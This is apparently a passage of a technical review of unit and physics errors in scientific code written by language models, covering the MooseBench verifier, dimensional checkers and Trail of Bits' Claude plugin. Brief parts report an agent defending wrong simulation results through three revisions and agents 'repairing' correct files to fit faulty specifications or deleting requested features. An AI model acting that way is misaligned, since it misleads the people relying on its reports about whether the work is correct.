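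Modelica has types such as `Concentration` and `Density`, and Dymola, a program that runs Modelica, can check their units. GPT-4o mostly declared its variables as plain real numbers, which bypassed the check. The fine-tuned model used the specific types and had no unit conflicts, though this may also be because it was trained to convert everything to SI at once. It still made 41 wrong conversions, which can't be detected from a type such as `Density`.

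Other studies describe unit errors without giving a rate. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write code for an asteroid-mining competition and examined more than 600 debugging iterations by hand. Inconsistent units and coordinates were the most critical and widespread source of error, even though the prompt warned about units. In one example, the code passed a distance in astronomical units to a routine that expected kilometres. When the routine found no orbit, the model tended to search a wider range of launch dates.

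Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate the growth of graphene in a furnace. They have a category for unit and parameter errors, but report only the stages at which these occurred. Claude entered carbon's molar mass as 12 kg/mol instead of 0.012, an error that a labelled input of "12 g/mol" would have prevented. GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45, and nobody noticed for 13 prompts because the check at that stage covered only the shape of the flow. The unit was right, but the model had probably calculated the speed for hot gas, since the ratio of the two speeds, 4.2, is also the ratio of the furnace temperature to the inlet temperature.

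Some error classifications have no category for unit errors. *SwarmFoam* (2026), a system of agents for simulating fluids, sorts failed runs into missing files and formatting errors. This leaves out wrong units that don't stop the run, as well as simulations that run but solve the wrong equations. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the latter in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*.

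For the newest models, failures that don't stop the run matter most. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested agents on scientific software, including the fluid simulator OpenFOAM. All eight OpenFOAM failures by Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came after the solver had started calculating on both required grids.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined 249 agent runs that ended in incorrect finite-element code. It classified the runs by how the agent's checks had failed, not by the kind of mistake, so the share of unit errors is unknown. In 28.5% of the runs, the agent's tests contained the same error as its code.

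## MooseBench: simulations that run but solve the wrong equations

An input file for MOOSE, an open-source platform for finite-element simulation, contains numbers without units, as a LAMMPS script does. But it also lists the terms of the equation the simulation will solve. In a study that first appeared in May 2026, Song and colleagues built a verifier that uses this list to work out which equation a file encodes and compares it with the one the user wanted. They tested it on MooseBench, a set of 220 requests written in ordinary technical English. In the current version of the study, three models wrote files from the requests alone, and 41% to 60% of the files that ran, depending on the model, described a different problem from the one requested.

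### One object for each term

Song and colleagues explain the structure of a MOOSE file with Darcy flow, the slow movement of a fluid through porous rock. The fluid's velocity is −(K/μ)∇p, where p is the pressure, K is the permeability of the rock and μ is the viscosity of the fluid. An incompressible fluid can't accumulate anywhere, so

−∇·((K/μ)∇p) = 0

A finite-element program divides the rock into small cells and solves an averaged version of this equation, known as the weak form. To get it, one multiplies the equation by a test function ψ and integrates over the whole region Ω. Integration by parts splits the result into a volume integral and an integral over the boundary Γ, where n is the outward direction:

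∫ ∇ψ·(K/μ)∇p dΩ − ∫ ψ(K/μ)∇p·n dΓ = 0

The solution is the pressure for which this holds for every suitable ψ. In MOOSE, an object called a Kernel supplies each volume integral, and boundary-condition objects determine what happens at the edges. The main parts of the Darcy file, slightly adapted, are:

```
[Kernels]
  [flow]
    type = DarcyFluxPressure
    variable = pressure
  []
[]
[BCs]
  [inlet]
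    type = DirichletBC
    variable = pressure
    boundary = left
    value = 1.0e6
  []
  [outlet]
    type = DirichletBC
    variable = pressure
    boundary = right
    value = 0.0
  []
[]
[Materials]
  [rock]
    type = GenericConstantMaterial
    prop_names = 'conductivity'
    prop_values = '1e-9'         # K/mu in m^2/(Pa.s)
  []
[]
```

`DarcyFluxPressure` is the volume integral, and it reads K/μ from the material property `conductivity`. The two `DirichletBC` objects fix the pressure at the left and right edges. The file has no boundary objects for the top and bottom edges, so the boundary integral is zero there and no fluid crosses them.

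MOOSE checks the types in such a file and rejects any object that lacks a required parameter or has a parameter of the wrong type. These checks establish that MOOSE can create each object, but not that the objects together form the intended equation. If a language model omits the `outlet` object, the file is still valid and MOOSE solves it without reporting an error. But the right edge is then sealed like the top and bottom, so the pressure is 1,000,000 everywhere and nothing flows.

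### Units that stay in the comments

The value 1.0e6 is in pascals and 1e-9 is in square metres per pascal-second. Only the second has a comment giving its units, and MOOSE ignores comments. MOOSE's documentation page *Phase Field Model Units* states that "there is no inherent unit system in MOOSE", so the user has to choose consistent units and use them throughout.

MOOSE has a unit converter. MOOSE's *Input File Syntax* explains that an input file can contain an expression such as `${units 10 bar -> Pa}`, which MOOSE replaces with the number 1,000,000. The source code, shown in MOOSE's *code coverage report* (2025), compares the exponents of the two units and stops with an error if they differ, so trying to convert bars to metres fails. But the result is a raw value, so if the file then uses it as a temperature, MOOSE has no record that it was a pressure.

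The target unit is optional. The expression `${units 10 bar}` looks like a quantity with a unit, but it returns the number 10. According to the documentation, the unit in this form is only a note to the reader. In the Darcy file, this expression would set the inlet pressure to 10 pascals instead of a million. A model that had seen units libraries in other languages could easily make this mistake.

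The converter's code of November 2025 also mislabels the atomic mass unit, giving it the dimension of mass cubed, so MOOSE would reject a correct conversion from atomic mass units to kilograms. The same report shows that MOOSE's tests had never triggered the error message for mismatched units.

### Rebuilding the equation from the file

Song and colleagues' verifier reads the file without running it. It looks up every Kernel in a table that lists 130 types and the term each one adds to the equation, and it uses a second table for 16 types of boundary condition. It then follows references to materials and functions to find the coefficients. For the Darcy file, this gives a pressure-driven flow term with the coefficient 10⁻⁹, a fixed pressure at each end, no flow through the other edges and no change over time.

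Song and colleagues call such a list a physics contract. It includes the terms, coefficients, boundary conditions, initial conditions, size of the region, and start and end times, as well as whether the problem is steady or changes over time. An expert wrote a reference file for each MooseBench request, and the verifier derived the intended contract from that file.

Before comparing two contracts, the verifier removes differences that don't affect the physics. It matches variables that have different names, for example, and combines two diffusion terms with coefficients 0.4 and 0.6 into one with coefficient 1. Each remaining item gets one of three results:

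- **Satisfied:** the item agrees with the intended contract, with numbers equal to within one part in a million.
- **Violated:** the item is missing, superfluous or different.
- **Unresolved:** the verifier can't tell, usually because the file uses an object outside the tables or calculates a value in a way the verifier can't follow.

One report lists two violations in a file that GPT-5.4 wrote for a problem with a temperature T and a concentration c. The diffusion coefficient for T is 1 instead of 30, and the source of c should depend on T but doesn't. The report lists four other items as unresolved, three of which concern a boundary condition whose type isn't in the table.

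The third category prevents the verifier from counting a file as fully satisfied if the file contains an object outside the tables. As a result, some correct files remain undecided.

Each file also gets a score from 0 to 1, the weighted share of checks it passes. A missing time derivative has the largest weight, 4, compared with 1 for a missing source term and 0.7 for a wrong coefficient. The weights are expert judgements, so the score is useful for comparing methods but is a poor measure of how wrong a particular simulation is.

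### Testing the verifier

A verifier of this kind can fail by reacting to harmless differences in wording or by missing changes in the physics. Song and colleagues tested for both failures by automatically altering the 220 reference files.

The verifier's result stayed the same after each of 962 harmless changes, such as renaming a variable, reordering blocks or splitting a term in two. A simpler method, which compares the original and changed files object by object, wrongly flagged 742 of them, all except the reorderings.

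They also made 1,313 harmful changes, including deleting or duplicating a term, doubling a coefficient, reversing the sign of a reaction and changing a boundary value. The verifier accepted none of them. It flagged 1,286 as violations in the right place and left 9, all doubled material coefficients, unresolved. The other 18 were deletions that left a file from which it could not reconstruct any equation.

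Song and colleagues then ran some of the altered files in MOOSE. All 77 harmless changes left the solution unchanged, and 75 of the 80 harmful ones that they could compare altered it. A harmful change can leave the solution unchanged too. For example, doubling K/μ in the Darcy file doubles the flow but leaves the pressure the same everywhere, because the pressure is fixed at both ends and the factor cancels.

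The audit covers only errors that a contract can express. The verifier doesn't examine the mesh, the solver's accuracy or the coordinate system. An error outside the audit's scope occurred in Chiang and He's graphene simulation, where early attempts assumed that the furnace was symmetric about its axis, although the copper foil lay off the axis. The mistake forced a complete rebuild at the last of six stages.

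### How many of the files that ran were wrong

The requests cover heat conduction, flow in porous rock, elasticity, plasticity and the evolution of material phases. A simple one is for the concentration of a substance across a thin membrane. The largest involves three chemicals that turn into one another in a tube, and its reference file has ten terms.

In the top three rows of the table, the model received only the request. In the bottom five, it first wrote its own contract from the request, then the file, and an automatic step corrected technical details such as parameter names. Each row covers 220 requests.

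| Model | Ran | Violated | Unresolved only | Fully satisfied | Violated, share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 | 27 | 59 | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 | 13 | 33 | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 | 6 | 30 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4, own contract | 132 | 75 | 18 | 39 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, own contract | 78 | 52 | 9 | 17 | 67% |
| GPT-6 Luna, own contract | 110 | 73 | 8 | 29 | 66% |
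| GPT-6 Sol, own contract | 143 | 97 | 9 | 37 | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, own contract | 133 | 40 | 18 | 75 | 30% |

"Ran" is a loose criterion because it includes files that started a calculation before the first error and files that showed no error within two seconds. But 272 of the 348 files in the upper rows ran to the end, and between 39% and 56% of these had a violation, so the loose criterion doesn't explain the result.

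GPT-6 Sol wrote more runnable files than GPT-5.4, but a larger share of them were wrong. GPT-6.1 Terra had twice as many fully satisfied files as Sol, although their counts of runnable files differed by only ten. The share of files that run is therefore a poor guide to the share that are right. Song and colleagues ran all the OpenAI models with reasoning turned off and gave them one attempt, so the same models would probably make fewer errors in normal use.

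Of the 180 wrong files in the upper rows, 104 had a wrong coefficient, 83 a wrong boundary condition, 30 a wrong term and 24 a wrong initial condition. Some files had more than one of these errors. The errors from GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek were mostly wrong coefficients, even though the prompt included instructions to copy every value from the request and never to substitute 1.0. Sonnet's most common error was a wrong boundary condition.

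Human experts made errors too. In the first version of the benchmark, 38 reaction terms in 34 of the 220 reference files had the wrong sign. MOOSE treats a positive coefficient in such a term as consumption, so with the wrong sign, a substance that should have decayed would have grown. A unit checker would have accepted either sign. Song and colleagues corrected the references and recalculated all the results.

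### Whether the violations changed the answer

A file can violate its contract and still give nearly the right solution. To find out how often this happens, Song and colleagues chose 98 requests in advance, tried to run the three models' files from the upper rows to completion, and compared the results with the reference files' results. They could compare results for 120 of the 294 files. Most of the others failed, couldn't be parsed, or used a different region or time span.

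| Verdict | Files compared | Median error | Error above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated | 63 | 1.93 | 56 |
| Fully satisfied | 48 | 0.000037 | 6 |

The error is the size of the difference between the two solutions, divided by the size of the reference solution. A solution that is zero everywhere has an error of 1, and the reference solution with every sign reversed has an error of 2. The typical wrong file was therefore useless rather than slightly inaccurate.

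Two of the violating files still agreed with the reference almost exactly. One was a false alarm, because it described a stretched elastic bar with an equivalent diffusion equation that the verifier didn't recognise. The other set a diffusivity through a parameter that MOOSE ignores, but the mistake had no effect because nothing in that problem diffused.

Of the six satisfied files with large errors, four were off by 1% to 3% and two by about 100%. Those two had the right equations, but their mesh cells were 1 or 2 mm wide, too coarse to resolve the layer about 0.3 mm thick where the important changes took place. The reference files used even coarser meshes, so neither the model's solution nor the expert's was reliable.

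### What a unit checker would have caught

Song and colleagues didn't run a unit checker on these files, so the answers here are an inference from their equations.

*Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (Habera and Zilian, 2026) describes a checker that could serve as a model. It works on UFL, a language in which users write the weak form of an equation as a formula. The user gives each variable and coefficient a reference quantity with a unit. The tool then applies the usual exponent rules to the formula, treating each spatial derivative as a division by a length, and stops with an error if the formula adds terms with different dimensions. In the paper's example, the Helmholtz equation −∇²u + κ²u = f, the first term has the dimension of u divided by length squared, so κ must have the dimension of one over length. If the user declares κ as a pure number, the tool reports an error.

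Song and colleagues illustrate silent failures with five wrong versions of one problem. A substance with concentration c diffuses in a rectangle with a round hole in the middle:

∂c/∂t − ∇·(D∇c) = s

D is the diffusivity and s is a source. No substance passes through the wall of the hole, and the concentration at the start is a given function c₀. If c is in moles per cubic metre, all three terms are in moles per cubic metre per second. The five versions all run and produce plausible pictures, and a unit checker would accept every one:

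- **An absorbing wall.** The wall of the hole absorbs the substance instead of blocking it. This usually means setting the concentration there to zero instead of the flux. Each condition equates a quantity with zero of the same kind.
- **No source.** Without s, the two remaining terms still have the same dimension.
- **A uniform material.** D should vary from place to place, but the file uses a single value, which is also a diffusivity.
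- **A steady problem.** The file leaves out ∂c/∂t and calculates the final state instead of the development over time. The other two terms still match.
- **A wrong starting state.** The file starts from another concentration, in the same unit as c₀.

A unit checker compares only the terms that are present, so it can't detect a missing source term or time derivative. To detect missing terms, a checker needs a statement of the intended problem, such as the contract.

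However, these five examples don't represent all the errors in MooseBench. Coefficients were the most common problem, and a unit checker would catch some of those errors. For example, MOOSE has two Kernels, `TimeDerivative` for ∂T/∂t and `HeatConductionTimeDerivative` for ρc∂T/∂t, where ρ is density and c is now the heat capacity. If a model uses the first in a heat equation, one term is in kelvins per second and the others are in watts per cubic metre, which a unit checker would reject without access to the request. For steel, ρc is about four million in SI units, so temperatures would even out about four million times too fast.

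A unit check would not reject a conductivity of 1 W/(m·K) when the requested value is 30. Song and colleagues don't report how many of the 104 files with wrong coefficients left out a factor and how many had a wrong number in the right unit.

The errors that Chiang and He found in their graphene simulation, also written for MOOSE, divide in a similar way. The gas in the furnace becomes about four times less dense as it heats up, so the term for methane carried by the flow must include the density ρ. The correct term is ∇·(ρuY), where u is the velocity and Y is methane's share of the mass, but GPT and Claude both wrote ∇·(uY). In the worst case, methane appeared to fall to 27% of its inlet level, which looked like a real chemical reaction. A unit checker would report the error if the diffusion term included ρ, as it should, because the two terms would then have different units. It would miss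 the error if the model had left ρ out of every term.

Another error was a missing factor (1 − θ), where θ is the share of the copper already covered with graphene. This factor slows growth as the surface fills up. It is a pure number, so leaving it out doesn't affect the units. Together with other errors in the surface chemistry, the omission made the copper fill up about 200 times too fast. The agent defended the wrong results through three revisions of the model, with arguments about the ratio of reaction speed to transport speed. To avoid relying on such explanations, Chiang and He set a numerical test for each stage in advance. With the reaction switched off, for instance, the amount of methane should be the same everywhere. This test exposes the missing density whether or not the units agree.

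### A correct file in the wrong units

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier has the opposite weakness. It compares raw values, so it flags a correct file if the author used a different system of units.

Their three-chemical request shows how this can happen. It gives the length of the tube as 10 cm, the diffusivity of the first chemical as 10⁻⁴ m²/s and its concentration at the inlet as 5 mol/m³. Three files might treat these values as follows:

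| File | Length | Diffusivity | Concentration | Physics | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in metres | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 5 | correct | satisfied |
| All in centimetres | 10 | 1 | 0.000005 | correct | violated |
| Numbers copied as given | 10 | 0.0001 | 5 | wrong | violated |

In the third file, the tube is 10 metres long and diffusion along it takes 10,000 times as long. The second file describes the right tube, but the verifier can't determine that from the numbers. If every value had a unit label, a unit checker would accept the second file and either reject the third for mixing centimetres and metres or convert the length.

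Engineers have good reasons to use units other than SI. The documentation of BlackBear, a simulation code built on MOOSE, lists five consistent systems in common use. One uses the millimetre, the tonne and the second, and gives stresses in megapascals. The stiffness of steel is about 200,000 in this system and 200 billion in SI.

It isn't known how many of the violations in MooseBench are false alarms of this kind. The instruction to copy the values from the request probably kept the number low, and the large errors in the solved subset show that most violations there were real. But that comparison excluded 29 files with a different region or time span, some of which may have been correct files in other units.

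Unit labels in both the file and the contract would remove the problem, since the verifier could convert everything to SI before comparing. The two kinds of check would then work well together. Song and colleagues list UFL among the languages that could have a similar verifier, so both checks could run on the same formula.

### Repair with a right or wrong specification

In real use there is no expert contract. The request is the only statement of the intended problem, and it must be translated into a contract before the verifier can use it. Song and colleagues had the model do the translation, then tested whether the verifier's reports helped the model correct its own files.

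Each model wrote a contract and a first draft of the file. It could then revise that draft once under each of three separate conditions. In the first, it was prompted to check the draft against the request and the contract. In the second, it received MOOSE's log from running the draft. In the third, it received the verifier's report of every difference between the draft and the contract. Song and colleagues scored the results against the expert contract, which the models hadn't seen. For four of the models, they repeated the first and third conditions with the expert contract in place of the model's own.

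| Model | First draft | Self-check, own contract | Report, own contract | Self-check, expert contract | Report, expert contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.620 | 0.625 | 0.607 | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.759 | 0.763 | 0.715 | 0.823 | 0.841 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.798 | 0.816 | 0.840 | 0.886 | 0.911 |

With the expert contract, all four models did better with the report than with the self-check. With the model's own contract, the report helped GPT-6 Sol but left the other three with worse files than they had started with. Of the three models not in the table, only Qwen3-32B did clearly better with the report than with the self-check.

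When the verifier's report lowered a score, the model had usually misread the request when writing the contract but got that point right in the draft. The verifier correctly reported the mismatch, and the model then introduced the error into the file by changing the draft to fit the contract. This happened in 28 of the 35 cases in which the report lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score, and in 30 of 54 for GPT-5.4. When the models checked their own drafts against the same faulty contracts, it happened in no cases for GPT-5.4 mini and 2 for GPT-5.4.

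Such a report doesn't show whether the draft or the contract is wrong. The prompt in this experiment called the listed violations "definite mismatches" and asked for a corrected file, not a corrected contract. In response, most of the models changed the file. An agent that receives a unit error also can't tell from the error which side is wrong. If it correctly wrote kilometres per hour in the model but mistakenly wrote metres per second in the specification, it can remove the error by changing either.

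To confirm that the contracts were at fault, Song and colleagues listed every point on which a contract disagreed with the expert's, then fixed a third of these points, then two thirds, then all that they could match. For the three models that the report had harmed, its advantage over the self-check grew at every step. For GPT-5.4, the advantage went from −0.037 to +0.038. Both conditions used the same corrected contract, but the corrections helped the report condition much more, so the verifier was better than the model at turning a correct specification into a correct file.

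Average accuracy isn't enough in a contract. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate contracts of the seven models tested, but it was among the models the report harmed most. Its drafts were also good, so when a draft and its contract disagreed, the contract was often wrong.

Running the files would not have revealed the damage. For GPT-5.4, 143 files ran after the report and 138 after the self-check, although the files were worse. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), a paper on simulations written from plain-language requests, warns that a model repairing a file from error messages may delete a requested feature because it causes an error. The paper also lists errors that go undetected after a completed run as one of four recurring failures.

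The first version of Song and colleagues' study was more optimistic, reporting that writing a contract and then repairing the file raised the average score for all three main models, from 0.744 to 0.816 for Sonnet. But most of Sonnet's gain came from writing the contract, before any repair, and the procedure kept a repair only if it raised the score. The later experiment kept every repair, so it better shows what the report itself contributes.

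### Asking a model to read the code

A MOOSE file names its terms, so a table is enough to recover the equation. Most scientific code is ordinary Python or Fortran, where the equation is spread over loops and array operations. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested in November whether a language model can read such code and identify the physics it contains.

The study used 32 short Python programs that solve standard equations for heat, waves and fluids. Each program had a set of four descriptions of the same system: the code, the equation, an English text and a table of numbers from running the program. Some sets had an error in one description, such as a reversed sign in the code. Eight open-weight models had to decide whether the four descriptions agreed and, if not, which one was wrong.

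The models reported a disagreement in 63% of the sets with altered code, but also in 47% of the sets with no error. A filter that keeps only sets with no reported disagreement would therefore pass 53% of the correct sets and 37% of those with faulty code. If half of the sets were correct before filtering, the formula used for ProofNet shows that filtering would raise that share only to 59%.

Altered code was the hardest error to detect. The models did best, at 88%, when the table of numbers came from a faulty program, probably because the numbers often grew without limit. They also tended to judge the table faulty when it was correct. Some of this distrust may have been reasonable, because each table came with a note that the physical units, grid spacing and time step were unavailable. Without these, nobody can calculate a diffusivity from the numbers, since faster diffusion looks the same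 as a longer run.

The models also relied on the names of variables and functions. When Berman and colleagues replaced these with meaningless names, the models' accuracy at identifying the wrong description fell by 4 percentage points. It fell even when the error was in the equation and the code was correct. This matters for units because programmers usually record them in names and comments when the code has no unit labels.

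In a second experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash judged whether a program was physically valid, first by reading it and then after running and testing it. With its higher thinking setting, Gemini 3.7 was right 93% of the time from reading alone, and running the code added about 2 points. Gemini 2.5 without thinking gained 9 points from running it. Both models did much better than the eight in the first experiment, although the tasks were different.

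A model could reach the correct verdict without finding the fault. With thinking turned on, Gemini 2.5 missed every actual defect in 31% of the programs it correctly called invalid. In one case without thinking, it noticed that the numbers had become meaningless but wrongly blamed the calculation of a shock wave's speed, when the real error was a reversed sign elsewhere. An agent that repaired the program based on this diagnosis would have changed a correct line.

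Gemini 3.7 found at least one real defect in every program it correctly rejected, but it accepted a faulty wave simulation that contained an extra force. The saved results matched the values Gemini expected when it compared them, but this test only examined behaviour that the faulty program had produced.

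## The Trail of Bits plugin: a language model supplies the unit labels

Most scientific and financial code uses raw values without unit labels, so a unit checker has nothing to compare until someone adds them. In March 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits released a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that has a language model add the labels. The model writes units next to the variables as comments, works out the units of the formulas, and reports where the two disagree. According to the release post, *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin*, the plugin found 93% of a set of known unit errors, compared with 50% for a plain prompt.

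### Tokens and prices as dimensions

Trail of Bits audits smart contracts, programs that hold and exchange digital tokens on a blockchain. Developers often write them in Solidity, a language without unit types. Trail of Bits' companion post *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis* treats each token as a base dimension, so adding an amount of token A to an amount of token B is as wrong as adding metres to seconds. The price of B in terms of A has the dimension A/B.

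Suppose a trading pool holds 400 of token A and 100 of token B, so one B costs 4 A. The pool's liquidity is the square root of the product of the two amounts, √(400 × 100) = 200. If a programmer calculates the price as the amount of A divided by the liquidity, the result is 2 instead of 4. The formula's dimension is A/√(AB) = √(A/B), which is the square root of a price, so a reviewer can reject it without knowing anything else about the exchange.

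The exchange Curve adds amounts of different tokens together in its "stable" pools. It can treat these tokens as one dimension because their issuers design them to keep nearly the same value. The shared label therefore relies on an economic assumption, and the labels would still match if one of the tokens collapsed in value.

Contracts usually store fractions as large whole numbers, so a label also needs a scale. `D27{UoA/tok}` means units of account (such as dollars) per token, multiplied by 10²⁷. The notation comes from Reserve Protocol, whose developers put such comments in their contracts. Pinhas and Samuels, in *Dimensional Analysis Plugin*, the plugin's README file, give this example, shown slightly shortened:

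```
// D27{buyTok/sellTok} = D27{UoA/sellTok} * D27 / D27{UoA/buyTok}
startPrice = mulDiv(sellPrices.high, D27, buyPrices.low)
```

The function `mulDiv(a, b, c)` computes a × b / c. Here it sets the opening price of an auction that sells one token and buys another. Dividing UoA/sellTok by UoA/buyTok cancels the unit of account and leaves buyTok/sellTok, which matches the comment. The scale is also right, since the exponents give 27 + 27 − 27 = 27. If the token for sale is worth up to $6 and the other at least $2, the result is 6 × 10²⁷ × 10²⁷ / (2 × 10²⁷) = 3 × 10²⁷, or three tokens bought for each one sold.

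If the programmer swaps the two prices, the result is in sellTok/buyTok, which contradicts the label. Leaving out the factor D27 gives a plain 3, which the rest of the contract would treat as 3 × 10⁻²⁷. The label also reveals this mistake because it includes the scale. But if the programmer swaps `high` and `low`, writing `sellPrices.low` and `buyPrices.high`, every label stays the same, so the labels don't reveal that the auction opens at the lowest exchange rate instead of the highest.

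### How much of the comparison is mechanical

The plugin works in four phases, each carried out by subagents, which are separate runs of the language model with their own instructions:

1. One subagent reads the code and writes a vocabulary of base units and common combinations to a file.
2. A group of subagents uses this vocabulary to label variables, function arguments and complicated arithmetic.
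3. Others carry the labels across function calls. If a function returns shares and the code that calls it stores the result as tokens, they note a mismatch.
4. The last group checks assignments, arithmetic and calls for mismatches, decides which ones are real, and grades their severity.

In the release post, Trail of Bits contrasts this with tools that rely on a model's judgement to find bugs, and says the plugin flags mismatches "mechanically" once the labels are in place. That is true only in a loose sense, because the plugin's instructions, in the version of June 2026, assign the comparison itself to language models. The main agent only coordinates and may not do any dimensional reasoning. One subagent per file then looks for bugs and confirms or refutes the mismatches from the previous phase. The subagents receive the rules for multiplying and dividing units in a text file with their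 prompts.

No step in these instructions turns the labels into equations and gives them to a solver, the way CamFort does for Fortran. Pinhas and Samuels list a connection to Slither, which analyses Solidity code, as optional. The Solidity compiler can't check the labels either, because it ignores comments.

The strictest rules concern coverage. The plugin keeps a list of every file that contains relevant arithmetic, and the main agent may not finish until each file has a status for each phase. If a subagent can't process a file, it gets one more attempt, and the final report must name the file and the reason. These rules make the plugin unlikely to skip a file without reporting it, but a file can be marked "validated" even if the subagent compared two labels wrongly.

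A later version of the instructions, from October, lists excuses that the model must not accept, including "The formula looks correct" and "The tests pass". Such a list would be unnecessary if a solver did the checking by comparing exponents.

The labels probably help even when a language model does the comparison. They replace one vague task, finding the bugs in a project, with many small ones, such as checking whether UoA/sellTok divided by UoA/buyTok gives buyTok/sellTok. They also leave a written record that a person can review. Since the labels have a regular format, a conventional program could compare them. Trail of Bits suggests a similar future tool, based on Slither, that would infer and check units throughout a project.

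### A recall figure without a precision figure

Trail of Bits tested the plugin on unit errors found during several of its unpublished audits, running the plugin and a baseline prompt ten times on each codebase. The plugin's recall, the share of known errors it found, was 93% with a standard deviation of 12%, compared with 50% and a standard deviation of 20% for the baseline.

Trail of Bits tested its own tool, and nobody else can repeat the test without the audits. The post doesn't give the number of codebases or errors, or the wording of the baseline prompt. It also doesn't cover errors that the auditors missed, since these could not be in the test set.

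The most important missing figure is precision, the share of reported errors that are real. Suppose 10 of a project's 1,000 formulas contain unit errors. At 93% recall, the plugin finds about 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 990 correct formulas, about half of its reports are real. If it wrongly flags 10%, only about one report in twelve is real, and a developer may stop reading the reports.

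In the formula used for ProofNet, q is the share of faulty formulas that pass and r is the share of correct formulas that pass. The test suggests that q is about 7% but leaves r unknown. Trail of Bits does say that a mismatch in the third phase is not necessarily a bug, because the model may have guessed a label badly. The fourth phase exists partly to remove such false alarms, but it could also remove a real error if a subagent finds a plausible reason to dismiss it.

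### When the label repeats the programmer's mistake

If the model misreads a variable, its label can agree with a wrong formula. A bug that Trail of Bits found in an audit of the company CAP Labs shows how this could happen. The relevant code, in simplified form, is:

```
decimals = token.decimals()
pricePerFullShare = vault.convertToAssets(decimals)
price = price * pricePerFullShare / decimals
```

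A vault holds tokens and issues shares in them, and the code is meant to calculate the price of a share from the price of a token. `convertToAssets` converts a number of shares into the number of tokens they are worth. One full share is typically stored as 10¹⁸, but the code passes `decimals`, which is only the number of decimal places, 18. It therefore calculates the value of 18 of the smallest units of a share instead of one full share.

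Dividing by 18 in the last line makes the mistake hard to notice. If a share is worth 1.05 tokens, the 18 fractions are worth 18.9, which the vault rounds down to 18. Dividing by 18 then gives exactly 1, so the share appears to be worth about 5% less than it is.

Correct labels make the error obvious, because `decimals` is a pure number and `convertToAssets` expects shares. But the programmer named the result `pricePerFullShare`, which suggests that the input was one full share. If a model relies on that name and labels `decimals` as `D18{share}`, it copies the programmer's misunderstanding into the label. The second line then appears to convert shares into tokens correctly, the third line multiplies by tokens and divides by shares, and all the labels agree despite the error.

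The plugin would probably catch this bug, because its instructions list the use of `decimals` in place of an amount as a warning sign. To catch similar mistakes, it relies on the model noticing that a name is misleading.

Experts can mislabel a function too. In its explanation of the CAP Labs bug, Trail of Bits describes the input of `convertToAssets` as a number of assets. In the ERC-4626 standard, which defines the function, the input is a number of shares and the output is a number of assets. Anyone who labelled the function from Trail of Bits' description would give the input and output the same unit, and a unit check would then miss a forgotten conversion between shares and assets.

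A label can also be right but too general. The release post shows code from the exchange Balancer in which a current price, a peak price and two limits are all labelled `price`. If one of them were in A per B and another in B per A, subtracting them would be meaningless, but the labels would match. The October instructions warn about prices with no clear numerator and denominator, though.

All the subagents that write labels use the same vocabulary file, so a mistake in it can spread through the whole project and into later runs, which reuse the file. The third phase can also hide a wrong label when it tries to repair labels that were too general. As with the misread specifications in MooseBench, such a repair can remove a mismatch by changing the side that was right.

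In the June version, the subagents mark each label they infer in the third phase as certain, inferred or uncertain, so a reviewer knows where to start. But if a variable's name looks clear and is misleading, the model may well mark the wrong label as certain. The plugin proceeds on its best guess without asking for approval and reports any uncertainties at the end.

Trail of Bits recommends that developers keep the vocabulary and the comments in their project permanently. People can then correct the labels, and later code changes have to agree with labels that somebody has read. If nobody reads them, a wrong guess becomes part of the project's documentation.

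### Labelling weather code by hand

Before language models could write labels, people had to find out what each variable meant. Danish and colleagues did this for part of the Weather Research and Forecasting model, which has more than half a million lines of Fortran. They chose files whose comments already gave the units of many variables. For the other variables, they alternated between running CamFort to see which units it could infer and looking up the original formulas in textbooks and papers.

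| Part of the weather model | Lines of code | Labels added | Time for CamFort to infer units | What turned up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide chemistry | 82 | 18 | 0.4 s | conversion from grams to micrograms with the factor inverted |
| Ocean mixing | 127 | 25 | 3.4 s | contradictory units for intermediate wind-speed values |
| Water vapour saturation | 693 | 28 | 20.7 s | a change in kelvins combined with a change in degrees Celsius |

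The last case was not a bug, because a change of one kelvin equals a change of one degree Celsius, but it showed that the code implicitly mixed the two scales.

The three parts used 71 labels for 902 lines, about one for every 13 lines. At that rate, the whole weather model would need nearly 40,000. This is a rough upper estimate, because at least a third of the labels in the ocean file were only documentation, and CamFort can work out many units from a few. CamFort can also suggest which variables to label first, but someone still has to find the unit of each variable on its list, and the comments are often incomplete or missing.

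Danish and colleagues concluded that the process can be only partly automated, because labels require knowledge of the subject and of what the programmer intended. The Trail of Bits plugin uses a language model to write these labels. It also uses a language model to compare them, which CamFort does exactly and in seconds. The two approaches could be combined, with a model writing the labels and a solver comparing them. CamFort already reads its labels from comments, so a model could add them without changing how the program runs.

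The hand-written labels had another advantage, which was that those from textbooks and papers were evidence from outside the program. A unit from a comment is weaker evidence because the same programmer may have written both the comment and the formula. A language model that labels code could also consult the original papers, but the plugin takes its vocabulary mainly from names, interfaces and patterns in the code.

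Labelling can reveal errors that the comparison would miss, such as the inverted conversion factor, which has the same unit as the correct one. CamFort could have shown that the code needed a conversion there, but a person probably noticed that the number was wrong.

### Checking each step with Pint

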